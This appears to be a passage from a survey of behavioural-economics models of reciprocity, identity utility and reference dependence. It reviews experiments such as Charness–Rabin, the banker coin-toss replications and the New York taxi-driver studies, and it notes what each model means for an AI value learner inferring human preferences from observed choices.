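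The formula explains part of what happened in Barcelona and Berkeley. B's kindness is 0.5 if she helps and −0.5 if she doesn't, so helping raises her utility by *f̃*ₐ, less the value of 25 units of money. After A has given up (550, 550), *f̃*ₐ is negative, and the formula predicts that B won't help. When A has no move, *f̃*ₐ is 0 and the prediction is the same, but about half of the B players helped. Rabin admits that he left out altruism that doesn't depend on the other person's behaviour, and suggests adding it by replacing *f̃*ₐ with *a* + (1 − *a*)*f̃*ₐ, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. A B player with a positive *a* may help an A who has no move. She should then be even more willing to help a kind A, but Charness and Rabin did not find this.

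### Why the formula needs beliefs about beliefs

Suppose A gives up (725, 0) and lets B choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375). If he expects her to choose (400, 400), he is sacrificing 325 for her benefit, and his kindness is 0.5. If he expects her to choose (750, 375), letting her decide is better for both of them than keeping (725, 0). His choice is then the only efficient option, and his kindness is 0 because he only pursued his own interest. To judge how kind he was, B needs a belief about what he expected her to do.

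In ordinary game theory, payoffs depend only on what the players do. Rabin used psychological games, a framework that Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti published in 1989, in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs. He argued that relabelling ordinary payoffs could not replace this framework, and gave the example of a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, although she prefers the opera and he prefers boxing. Suppose she expects him to go to the boxing. If she thinks he expects her there too, she sees his choice as cooperative and prefers to join him. If she thinks he expects her at the opera, she sees him as deliberately leaving her alone and may prefer to stay away out of spite. Her preference can reverse even though his action is the same, so a table that assigns one payoff to each pair of actions cannot represent it.

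Rabin calls an outcome a fairness equilibrium if both players are doing what is best for them given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. A game can have several such equilibria. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4*X* and mutual defection gives each *X*, while a lone defector gets 6*X* and the cooperator gets 0. If both players expect cooperation, cooperating is worth 4*X* + 0.75 and defecting is worth 6*X* + 0.25, so they cooperate as long as *X* is below 0.25. If both expect defection, defecting is worth *X* − 0.25 and cooperating is worth −0.75, so they defect whatever the value of *X*.

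A guilty Fehr–Schmidt player is also a conditional cooperator, so this game alone does not separate the theories. Rabin's next example separates them by removing the second player's option to defect. A Fehr–Schmidt player with β above one third will still cooperate, because she would feel guilty about getting 6*X* while the other gets nothing. In Rabin's model, the first player defects, because the second had no choice but to cooperate and so showed no kindness to return.

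### When players take turns

Rabin wrote his model for games in which both players move at once. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, showed that it can give strange results when one player moves first. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which the second mover plans to cooperate whatever the first mover does. The first mover cooperates, so the second mover never has to follow through on rewarding a defection. In the experiments the paper cites, second movers almost never rewarded defection.

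Their solution is to have players revise their beliefs after every move. A player treats what the other did as deliberate, reassesses how kind it was, and then makes the best choice from that point on. Player *i*'s utility is

U*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* + *Y* × κ × λ

where κ is *i*'s kindness to the other player, λ is how kind *i* believes the other player is, and *Y* is *i*'s sensitivity to reciprocity. Kindness is again measured from the midpoint of what the other player could have received, but Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave out the division, so it is an amount of money.

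Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0 each, and a second mover who exploits a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. After a defection, the second mover defects. After cooperation, she cooperates if her *Y* is above 1 and defects if it is below 0.5. Between those values, she cooperates with probability 2 − 1/*Y*, which is two thirds at *Y* = 0.75. This middle range exists because the first mover's kindness depends on what he expects. His cooperation gives her 1 if he is sure she will cooperate and 2 if he expects her to exploit him, so the more likely he thinks she is to cooperate, the less kindness she has to return.

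They also made the definition of an inefficient option independent of beliefs. An option now counts as efficient unless another is at least as good for everyone however the other player responds, and better for someone in at least one case. An A who gives up (725, 0) is therefore kind even if he was hoping for 750. Charness and Rabin had added the (800, 0) version to rule out that hope, since letting B decide could then only lose A money. In each version, 16 of 42 B players helped. This fits the later definition better than Rabin's, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 42 people in each group.

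*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports an experiment that tested the theory in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game. To calculate each player's best choice, the experimenters asked players what they expected and what they thought others expected of them. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts. About 80 percent of first movers made a choice that was best for a selfish player, a reciprocal player or both, and nearly all the others were kinder than the theory allows. The 80 percent includes people whose choices the selfish model explains equally well, so it is weaker support for the theory than it may seem.

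*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) combines reciprocity with a concern for equality. Its measure of kindness compares the two players' payoffs with each other and is then adjusted for intention, whereas Rabin compares one player's payoff with what she might have received. In Charness and Rabin's account of the model, B forgives a harmful move if A was only trying not to end up behind, but resents a refusal to share when A is ahead. Falk and Fischbacher report that their theory explains the main findings from the ultimatum, dictator and public-good games and the prisoner's dilemma, and why the same consequences provoke different responses in different settings.

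### A version with one switch

Charness and Rabin's own model is much simpler. B's utility is again *w*π*ₐ* + (1 − *w*)π*ᵦ*, with a weight that depends on the situation:

- *w* = ρ if B is ahead of A
- *w* = σ if B is behind A
- subtract θ from either one if A has misbehaved

The Fehr–Schmidt model for two players is the special case with ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0.

They fitted the model to 903 choices by B players, using the logit rule and one set of weights for everybody. The estimates were 0.42 for ρ, 0.02 for σ and 0.11 for θ. B players therefore cared a good deal about an A who had less than they did and hardly at all about one who had more. Once A had misbehaved, the weight on a richer A fell to −0.09. The near-zero σ supports Nunnari and Pozzi's suspicion that some of the envy economists measure in games is really a response to how the other player behaved.

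With these estimates, the model predicts that 44 percent of B players will choose (750, 375) over (400, 400) when A has not misbehaved, which is about right, since the real shares were between 38 and 50 percent. When A has misbehaved, it predicts 30 percent, far above the real shares of 7 and 18 percent. A single θ applies to every kind of misbehaviour in the data, including the games in which B players passed up free chances to punish, so its estimate is too small for the games in which they withdrew their help.

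The modeller also has to decide which of A's moves count as misbehaviour and turn the switch on. Charness and Rabin classified the moves themselves, counting a move as misbehaviour if it violated a standard of concern for the total payoff and for the person with the lowest payoff. A standard based on inequality gave much the same results, so their data could not show which standard people use. A value learner could easily borrow the switch, but it would need labels for misbehaviour, which are themselves value judgments.

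In an appendix, Charness and Rabin sketch a fuller model that works out from the game how badly each player has behaved. They concede that it has many degrees of freedom and don't recommend fitting it to data in that form.

### The cost of modelling intentions

The experiments provide strong evidence that history matters, at least when one person has harmed another. The evidence for any particular formula is much weaker, and using one requires information that most records of behaviour lack. For example, a record of B's choices and payoffs would not include the (550, 550) that A turned down. Even with that information, a learner would have to guess what B thought A was expecting. Laboratory experimenters can ask about such beliefs, but Charness and Rabin did not, so they could not draw sharp conclusions about why first movers acted as they did.

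Knowing everyone's preferences may not be enough to predict what they will do. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's example, if both players have a *Y* above 1, the first mover may cooperate because he expects goodwill or defect because he expects hostility, and either expectation can be correct. Rabin found that every game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody is kind. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, some longer games have no such equilibrium, since players can earn each other's goodwill through repeated generosity. Both models also assume that players know how much the others care about reciprocity. *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others* (Sohn and Wu, 2021) relaxes this assumption, which makes the model more realistic but adds another set of unobserved beliefs.

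The two main formulas give opposite results when the stakes rise. In Rabin's, multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes kindness matter less, because kindness is a ratio and stays the same while the money grows. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, κ and λ are both amounts of money, so their product grows a hundredfold while the material payoff grows tenfold. The sensitivity *Y* that guarantees cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma therefore falls from 1 to 0.1, and a *Y* fitted to small laboratory stakes would predict extraordinary gratitude and vengefulness in a salary negotiation. Economists can rescale *Y* for each new setting, but then the value fitted in one setting does not transfer to another.

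This flexibility makes the theories hard to refute. Nicklisch and Wolff (2012) compared a reciprocity model with behaviour in their own bargaining game and concluded that it accommodated their observations but did not predict them. They connected this with the economist Joel Sobel's earlier criticism that such models are not specific enough.

The relevant history may also involve people who have no part in the current choice. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2024) had players decide whether to give to a stranger, sometimes after receiving a gift from someone else. Their model combines altruism, inequity aversion and indirect reciprocity, which here means passing a kindness on to a third person. Altruism and indirect reciprocity both encouraged passing kindness on, while inequity aversion discouraged it. If a learner recorded only how the recipient had treated the giver, its data would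 omit the earlier gift and the generosity would appear to have no cause.

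## Identity utility: the Akerlof–Kranton model

People avoid some actions because of who they think they are, even when those actions wouldn't help or harm anyone else. A man might turn down a well-paid nursing job because he sees nursing as women's work, and neither inequity aversion nor reciprocity would explain his refusal. *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) added this motive to the utility function.

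### Self-image in the utility function

They write person *j*'s utility as

U*ⱼ* = U*ⱼ*(*aⱼ*, *a₋ⱼ*, *Iⱼ*)

where *aⱼ* is what she does, *a₋ⱼ* is what everyone else does, and *Iⱼ* is her identity, or self-image. The first two were already standard in economics, because they determine what she consumes. Identity has a function of its own:

*Iⱼ* = *Iⱼ*(*aⱼ*, *a₋ⱼ*; *cⱼ*, *εⱼ*, *P*)

Here *cⱼ* is how she sorts herself and other people into social categories, such as men and women. *P* is the set of prescriptions, meaning the behaviour and ideal characteristics that go with each category, and *εⱼ* is her own characteristics. She gains identity utility when she belongs to a high-status category, resembles its ideal member or acts as its members should, and loses it when she breaks a prescription.

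The second formula also includes other people's actions, so those actions can threaten her self-image. Akerlof and Kranton cite Padavic's study of coal handlers at a power plant, where men refused a female colleague help that they routinely gave each other. On Akerlof and Kranton's reading, a woman doing a "man's job" made the men feel less like men, and they acted against her to restore their sense of manhood.

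Akerlof and Kranton use the word "prescriptions" instead of "norms" because economists often assume that people obey norms to escape punishment. In the Akerlof–Kranton model, people follow prescriptions mainly to maintain their self-image, so a prescription can affect what they do in private.

### One person's breach, another's response

Akerlof and Kranton's main example is a game with two activities. Each person gets V from doing the activity she likes and 0 from the other. Everyone thinks of herself as a Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. Person One likes Activity One, so she has no conflict, but Person Two likes Activity Two.

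If Person Two does what she likes, she loses *Iₛ* in identity (*s* for "self"). Person One loses *Iₒ* (*o* for "other") because a fellow Green has broken the prescription. Person One can then respond, for example by mocking or shunning Person Two. Responding restores Person One's identity but reduces her utility by *c*, and it reduces Person Two's utility by *L*.

| What happens | Person One gets | Person Two gets |
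|---|---|---|
| Person Two does Activity One | V | 0 |
| Person Two does Activity Two, no response | V − I*ₒ* | V − I*ₛ* |
| Person Two does Activity Two, Person One responds | V − *c* | V − I*ₛ* − L |

Person One responds if *c* is less than I*ₒ*, and Person Two takes this into account before she chooses. There are four possible outcomes:

- If I*ₛ* is greater than V, Person Two does Activity One whatever Person One would do.
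- If V is greater than I*ₛ* and *c* is greater than I*ₒ*, Person Two does Activity Two and Person One puts up with it.
- If *c* is less than I*ₒ* and V is greater than I*ₛ* + L, Person Two does Activity Two and Person One responds.
- If *c* is less than I*ₒ* and V lies between I*ₛ* and I*ₛ* + L, the threat of a response deters Person Two.

Take V = 10, I*ₛ* = 4, I*ₒ* = 5, *c* = 3 and L = 8. If Person Two did Activity Two, Person One would retaliate, giving up 3 to avoid losing 5. Person Two would end up with 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, so she does Activity One and gets 0. Person One never has to carry out the threat, and an observer would see both people doing Activity One without conflict.

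Suppose the government taxes Person One's retaliation at more than 2. Retaliating is no longer worthwhile, so Person Two switches to Activity Two and gets 6, while Person One's utility falls from 10 to 5. Total utility rises from 10 to 11. Akerlof and Kranton point out that no policy can protect Person One from discomfort and also protect Person Two from retaliation. A value learner that advised on such a policy would have to decide whether to count discomfort at someone else's free choice.

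Person One's response resembles punishment in Rabin's model of reciprocity, and Akerlof and Kranton suspect that people who punish unkindness are also protecting their self-image. But Person Two hasn't taken money from Person One or tried to hurt her, so a measure of kindness based on material payoffs would not count the breach as unkind.

### Why the model needs outside evidence

Person Two may do Activity One because she likes it, because she cannot bear to break the prescription, or because she fears the response if she does. A learner that saw only her choice would probably infer that she likes it. But the three explanations lead to different predictions once circumstances change. If responding became too burdensome to be worthwhile, she would switch only if her reason had been fear. If she moved to a place where nobody, including herself, expected Greens to do Activity One, she would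 switch whether her reason had been fear or the prescription, but not if she likes the activity.

Separating these explanations requires evidence about categories and prescriptions from outside the choices themselves. Without it, a modeller can explain any choice after the fact. For example, if Person Two does Activity Two, the modeller could say that she thinks of herself as a Red. Fehr and Schmidt raised the same objection to Binmore and Shaked's appeal to social norms. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that people disagree about categories and prescriptions, that they partly choose their own identities, and that advertisers and politicians try to change the prescriptions.

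Akerlof and Kranton's own evidence consists mostly of examples. They also ran a telephone survey of 70 households in Fremont, California, about a fictional carpenter who teases his firm's first female carpenter. Most respondents (84 percent) thought it at least somewhat likely that he teased her because he felt less masculine. However, the same share thought he might be worried that he and his friends could no longer joke around, and 80 percent thought he might fear teasing from his coworkers. The survey shows that people find the identity explanation believable, but it can't show that identity causes such behaviour.

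Economists later began to measure prescriptions by asking people which actions others would consider appropriate. Another approach is to change people's group membership, or how much they are thinking about it, and see whether their choices change.

### Groups based on paintings

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, created groups in the laboratory. In the main version, participants picked the painting they preferred in each of five pairs, without knowing that one was by Paul Klee and the other by Wassily Kandinsky. Their choices put them in the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. In other versions, they drew a coloured slip from an envelope instead. Participants then solved a problem together in an online chat, divided tokens between two other people, and played a selection of 24 two-person games, many of them from Charness and Rabin's experiments. A control group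 played only the games.

Participants put 47 percent more weight on the payoff of a poorer person, and showed 93 percent less envy of a richer one, when that person belonged to their own group rather than the other group. They were also 19 percent more likely to reward members of their own group for good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish them for bad behaviour.

A 47 percent increase can change a decision. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator who puts a weight of 0.35 on a poorer outsider gives that person nothing, but she would put a weight of about 0.51 on a poorer member of her own group and give half. The 93 percent fall is harder to interpret, because it may be a small change if the weight was small to begin with. In Charness and Rabin's data, players who were behind showed almost no envy on average.

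One alternative explanation is that people favour their own group because they expect its members to return the favour. Chen and Li cite experiments by Yamagishi and Kiyonari in which players cooperated more with their own group when both players moved at once, but not when they moved first and the other player could respond directly. This explanation doesn't work for the second movers in Chen and Li's games, because they made the final choice and could expect nothing in return from the other player.

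Labels alone often have no effect once people's own money is at stake. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini found no significant difference between cooperation within groups and cooperation across groups when the groups were only labels, but they did find one when the groups were more salient. Eckel and Grossman found that belonging to a named team was not enough to overcome self-interest, but that solving problems as a team increased cooperation. The chat in Chen and Li's experiment may therefore limit how well their estimates apply to groups whose members have never interacted.

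In-group bias also varies among real groups. In Vietnamese villages, Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen found that the Khmer, a poor minority, strongly favoured their own group. The Vietnamese majority and the richer Chinese minority showed no bias when matched with Khmer, but did when matched with each other. Individuals seem to differ too. Kranton and Sanders (2017) argue in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences* that a person's tendency to favour groups may explain more of the bias than the history or nature of the division. A learner that multiplied everyone's generosity by 1.47 whenever two people shared a label would miss both kinds of variation.

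### Reminders of ethnicity and race

Researchers can't randomly assign people to an ethnic group, but they can randomly remind some people of their own. Psychologists call such a reminder a prime. Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2010) used primes in *Social Identity and Preferences* to study patience and attitudes to risk.

In their model, *x*₀ is what a person would choose if identity played no role, *x*_C is what her category prescribes, and *w* is the weight she puts on the category. Her best choice is the weighted average

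*x* = (1 − *w*) × *x*₀ + *w* × *x*_C

A prime temporarily raises *w*, which moves her choice towards the prescription. Suppose she would need 10 percent interest to wait a week for her money, and her group's norm is 2 percent. With *w* = 0.25 she asks for 8 percent, and if a prime raises *w* to 0.5 she asks for 6 percent.

The first experiment involved 71 Asian-American and 66 white students at Harvard. Half answered questions about the languages their families spoke and how long their families had lived in the United States, and the rest answered questions about meal plans and cable television. All the students then made 46 choices between a smaller payment and a larger, later one. Among Asian-American students, the family questions lowered the median interest rate required to wait a week from 8.8 to 2.1 percent. The questions had no significant effect on white students, or on either group's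 willingness to take risks.

A second experiment with 511 students at Temple University and the University of Michigan produced less stable results. A reminder of race made Black students whose families had long lived in the United States more patient, and at Temple their median required interest rate fell from 23.2 to 10.9 percent. But the effect was statistically significant only at Michigan (p = 0.006, against 0.353 at Temple). In every group, at least 35 percent of students said they had doubted some of the payment promises. When Benjamin and colleagues excluded the doubters, the estimate hardly changed but was no longer significant in the smaller sample. Reminders of gender had no effect, although Benjamin and colleagues had reported one in an earlier draft.

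The inference from these experiments is also partly circular. Benjamin and colleagues deliberately chose identities whose norms they did not know, and inferred the norms from how people responded. Some social scientists had argued that Black American identity includes a norm of impatience. When the prime made students more patient, the model implied that the norm favours patience. A shift towards impatience would have fitted the model equally well, so these results can't test whether people follow their group's prescriptions.

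### The bankers who tossed coins

A stronger test starts with a prediction about the norm and then repeats the experiment elsewhere. After a series of financial scandals, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether bankers' professional identity favours dishonesty. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked about half of them seven questions about their jobs. The others answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched.

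Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about 20 dollars, but participants got paid only if they earned at least as much as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half the time. The control group reported winning 51.6 percent of tosses, and the bankers reminded of their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent (p = 0.033). Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26 percent of the reminded bankers had cheated.

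They repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries and asked 222 students questions about banking. Neither group became significantly more dishonest. Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, drew attention to these groups' reported winning rates, which appeared only in the supplementary material. The table also includes Asian-Pacific bankers from a later replication, divided by whether they knew of this kind of research:

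| Group | Control | Reminded of job or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, 2014 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Other employees, 2014 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students, 2014 | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Asian-Pacific bankers who knew of such research | 55% | 56% |
| Asian-Pacific bankers who did not | 52% | 53% |

In the 2014 data, the bankers in the control group were unusually honest. Collins points out that one could use the same numbers to argue that, outside work, bankers are more honest than other people, though he believes both interpretations are based on noise. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, proposed instead that thinking about work led the bankers to apply professional skills to a task with competitive pay. Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, questioned whether the job questions had activated a professional identity at all, since they could also have brought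 to mind money or the stereotype of the greedy banker. The student experiment is some evidence against the money explanation.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region, 148 in the Middle East and 514 people in other professions. They found some dishonesty among the bankers, but no significant effect of the job questions in any group.

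The Middle Eastern result is hard to interpret because the job questions may not have made participants think about banking. In a word-completion test meant to check this, participants reminded of their jobs produced hardly more banking words than the others. The test may have been at fault, since many people in the region completed the fragment for "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove. In the Asia-Pacific sample, the job questions did increase the number of banking words (p = 0.001), yet the reported winning rate rose by only about one percentage point. If everyone had reported their tosses honestly, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would have been about 2.8 points in the 2014 study and 1.3 points in the Asia-Pacific one. An effect of 6.6 points should have been easy to see in the larger Asia-Pacific sample.

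Cohn and colleagues replied that the new samples were too different to test their result. *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports that, according to them, their bank had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes and did trading and investment banking, while the new participants worked for commercial banks. They also argued that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to take part after the publicity. Rahwan and colleagues raised the same concern. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that they approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to take part.

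In their reply, Cohn and colleagues reasonably defend the result for that one bank, but they give up much of their original conclusion. In 2014 they wrote about the business culture of "the banking industry". By 2019 they were stressing that they had never meant to imply that all banks have a problematic culture. If the effect depends on the bank, "banker" is too broad a category for predicting behaviour, and a learner would need to know the prescriptions at each workplace.

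Other studies have not supported the original claim. Maurer used the same design in a small sample of German cooperative banks and found no evidence of greater dishonesty. Collins also describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which financial professionals behaved more honestly in a financial context, although that experiment varied the setting of the decision rather than reminding people of their identity. As of 2026, large replication projects across the social and behavioural sciences had reproduced only about half of the significant findings they tested, so a p-value of 0.033 from 128 people was not strong evidence.

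These failures are stronger evidence against short reminders as a measuring tool than against identity utility itself. Collins dismisses the 2014 result but still thinks that months of working in a bank could change how honest someone is, because colleagues influence people far more than seven survey questions do. To test that, researchers would have to follow people as they join and leave banks, and separate the effect of the job from the kind of person who chooses it.

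## Reference dependence: gains, losses and expectations

An employee who expected a salary of 45,000 dollars will see 50,000 as a gain, while one who expected 60,000 will see it as a loss. A person's reference point is the level against which she judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Unlike envy, reciprocity and identity, reference dependence can change how much a person values her own money even when no one else is involved.

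### Prospect theory's value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this idea precise in 1979 with prospect theory, a model of choice under risk. They replaced the utility of total wealth with a value function *v*(*x*), where *x* is how far an outcome is above or below the reference point. A loss lowers *v* more than an equal gain raises it, which economists call loss aversion. Sensitivity also diminishes with distance from the reference point, so the difference between losing $10 and losing $20 matters more than the difference between losing $110 and losing $120.

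In the simplest version, a gain of *x* dollars is worth *x* and a loss of *x* dollars is worth −λ*x*, where λ is the loss-aversion ratio. Suppose someone with λ = 2 is offered a coin toss that wins her 15 dollars or loses her 10. The toss is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −2.5, so she refuses it, as she would for any prize below 20 dollars. A person who cared only about her total wealth would almost certainly accept, because 10 or 15 dollars hardly changes it. AI researchers have since borrowed the value function for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method of training language models.

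To use the function, a modeller has to know the reference point. Suppose a person can have 50 dollars for certain or toss a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. To include diminishing sensitivity, let a gain of *x* dollars be worth √*x* and a loss of *x* dollars be worth −2√*x*. If her reference point is zero, the certain 50 dollars is worth 7.1 and the toss is worth 5, so she takes the money. If she was already counting on 100 dollars, the certain option is a loss of 50, worth −14.1, and the toss is worth −10, so she tosses the coin. Prospect theory has no rule for choosing between the two reference points. Most economists used the status quo, meaning what the person already had, but a modeller could pick whichever point fitted the data.

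### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to happen. They argued that the status quo is the wrong reference point in many ordinary cases. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither has lost anything she owned. In most experiments people expect to keep what they have, so the status quo and expectations predict the same results.

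Their utility function adds a gain–loss term to ordinary consumption utility:

*u*(*c* | *r*) = *m*(*c*) + μ(*m*(*c*) − *m*(*r*))

Here *c* is what the person gets, *r* is what she expected and *m* is consumption utility. In the piecewise-linear version, μ multiplies gains by η and losses by ηλ, so η measures how much gains and losses matter overall. She feels gains and losses separately for each kind of good, such as shoes and money. If she was unsure what would happen, she compares the outcome with each outcome she had thought possible, weighted by its probability. Someone who gets 50 dollars after expecting either 0 or 100 feels a mixture of gain and loss.

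Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 90 dollars to a shopper with η = 1 and λ = 2. She thought the shop was equally likely to give the shoes away or to charge far more than she would ever pay. The price turns out to be 75 dollars.

- If she buys, her consumption utility is 90 − 75 = 15. Compared with getting free shoes, she has lost 75 dollars, which counts as −150. Compared with getting no shoes, she has gained 90 and lost 75, which counts as 90 − 150 = −60. Each comparison has a weight of one half, so the total is 15 − 75 − 30 = −90.
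- If she doesn't buy, she loses shoes that she half expected to have, which counts as 0.5 × (−180) = −90.

The two are equal, so 75 dollars is the most she will pay. If she had been sure of not getting the shoes, her limit would be 60 dollars, and if she had been sure of getting them free, it would be 90. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. The price she expected also matters. If she had been sure of buying at 30 dollars, she would pay up to 100, because paying 100 is a smaller loss when she expected to pay 30 than when she expected to pay nothing. A learner that took her highest acceptable price as the value of the shoes would therefore estimate it at anywhere from 60 to 100 dollars, although the shoes are worth 90 to her in every case.

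Her expectations also have to be realistic. Kőszegi and Rabin define a personal equilibrium as a plan that she will want to carry out once she expects to. More than one plan can qualify. At a known price of 120 dollars, a shopper who expected to buy the shoes would buy them, since buying is worth −30 and backing out is worth 120 − 180 = −60. A shopper who expected not to buy them would not. If people always choose the best of these plans, she buys only when a known price is below 90, as she would without loss aversion. On this assumption, reference dependence affects choices only when there is uncertainty.

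Even a fully rational shopper can have a plan that makes her worse off. If the shoes will be either free or 45 dollars with equal probability, her only consistent plan is to buy at both prices. With η = 1 and a λ above 7, the risk of paying 45 dollars instead of nothing bothers her so much that she would be better off if the shop did not sell them. Typical estimates of λ are far lower, but the example shows that a person's choices need not reveal what is best for her.

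Kőszegi and Rabin hoped to leave modellers with no free choices, but they acknowledge that some remain. For example, the modeller has to decide when a shopper started thinking about a purchase, which sales records seldom show. A shopper who has thought about a pair of shoes for weeks arrives at the shop with expectations already formed, while one who first notices them in the window forms hers when she sees the price.

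### Why taxi drivers go home

New York taxi drivers can usually stop work when they like, so economists have used their hours to look for reference points outside the laboratory. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) studied three samples of shifts, the largest covering 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers. In two of the samples, drivers worked shorter hours on days when an hour of driving paid more, the opposite of what standard theory predicts.

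Economists describe this relationship with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours when hourly earnings rise by 1 percent. A driver who always stops at 200 dollars has an elasticity of about −1, because he works ten hours when he earns 20 dollars an hour and eight when he earns 25. In the two larger samples, the main estimates ranged from −1.31 to −0.93. The average among inexperienced drivers was approximately −1. Camerer and colleagues concluded that many drivers had a daily income target and experienced falling short of it as a loss.

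A fixed target also implies that drivers would work less on days they knew would be good, which seems unlikely. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the target is the income a driver expects, so it rises on days when he expects to earn more, and only unexpectedly high earnings can make him stop early. This fits evidence that stadium vendors are more likely to work at games where they can expect to earn more.

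The economist Henry Farber doubted that drivers had income targets. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he used new data to study whether drivers stopped work after each trip. Income so far did predict stopping, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for differences between drivers and other factors. In 2008 he fitted a model with an unobserved income target for each shift. Drivers were much more likely to stop once they reached the estimated target, but the target varied so much from shift to shift that he thought it would be of little use for prediction.

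In *New York City Cab Drivers’ Labor Supply Revisited*, Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalysed Farber's data using Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. They gave each driver two targets, one for income and one for hours, and treated working longer than expected as a loss. They set these targets to his average income and hours on earlier shifts on the same day of the week, rather than estimating them from his decision to stop.

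A driver who expects to earn 200 dollars in ten hours has two targets, and he reaches the income target first on a good day and the hours target first on a bad day. Crawford and Meng found that when drivers stopped depended more on the target they reached second, which was hours after a good start and income after a bad one. A driver without targets should not behave differently after a lucky morning, since a little extra money hardly affects his wealth and, in these data, does little to predict his afternoon earnings.

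This is good evidence that drivers' expectations mattered in Farber's data, but weaker evidence for any particular version of the model. An early draft of Crawford and Meng's paper reported the reverse pattern, which would also have fit their theory. They later attributed that result to a biased way of separating good days from bad.

Much larger datasets made the simple income target hard to defend. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, obtained electronic records of every taxi trip in the city from 2009 to 2013 and analysed about five million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so a record that overstates a driver's hours also understates his hourly earnings, and such errors make the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings look negative. To isolate real changes in pay, Farber used the average earnings of other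 drivers on the same day, much as Camerer and colleagues had. This correction changed the estimated elasticity from −0.10 to 0.59. The positive value means that drivers worked longer when driving paid more.

Farber also checked whether targets matter only on days when earnings are close to what drivers expected. A loss-averse driver stops before reaching his target if pay is far below expectations and continues past it if pay is far above. With a λ of 1.5 and otherwise ordinary preferences, drivers should stop at their target when hourly earnings are between about 14 percent below and 13 percent above expectations, a range that covered about 98 percent of days. On the half of days when average earnings were within 2 percent of expectations, the elasticity was still 0.38, far from −1. It was lower than the 0.58 on other days, which Farber took as a weak hint of reference dependence.

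Only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was unexpected, so targets based on expectations could not explain much of drivers' behaviour. New drivers with low labour-supply elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to work longer when pay was good.

Farber found that taxi drivers earned no more per hour in the rain, because slow traffic cancelled out the extra demand. This is evidence against the popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in the rain, that drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. There were still 7 percent fewer taxis on the road in wet hours, and Farber suspected that drivers dislike driving in the rain.

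Farber's correction relies on surprises shared by all drivers on a given day, so it could miss a driver's response to his own luck. Thakral and Tô (2021) looked at individual drivers' earnings and found that money earned late in a shift increased their chance of stopping more than money earned earlier did. A reference point that adjusts slowly to the day's income could explain this.

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, offer a different explanation. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx brings in a large fare but leaves the driver where passengers are scarce. He can expect to earn little for a while, so going home is sensible even if he has no earnings target. They also found that drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts and could produce the negative elasticities reported in 1997. Their model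 of drivers who look ahead but have no reference point, estimated on 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012, reproduced both patterns.

Their result shows that these patterns can be explained without reference points, though drivers may still have them. A value learner whose data showed that drivers went home after large fares, but not where those fares had taken them, could infer a preference about income when the actual cause was a shortage of passengers there.

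### Changing expectations in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can change what people expect and leave everything else the same. Two experiments published in 2011 supported Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. Abeler, Falk and colleagues found that people worked more when they could expect to earn more. Ericson and Fuster found that expectations also affected whether people would exchange an object they had just received for another one. Later experiments found weaker or contradictory effects, both on exchange (Heffetz and List, 2014; Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) and on how much people worked (Gneezy, Goette and colleagues, 2017).

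In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue that the experimenters in all these tests wrongly assumed that everyone is loss averse. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning that they give gains more weight than losses (λ below 1). The theory predicts that they will respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so the average response across both groups could be close to zero even if everyone's reference point was an expectation.

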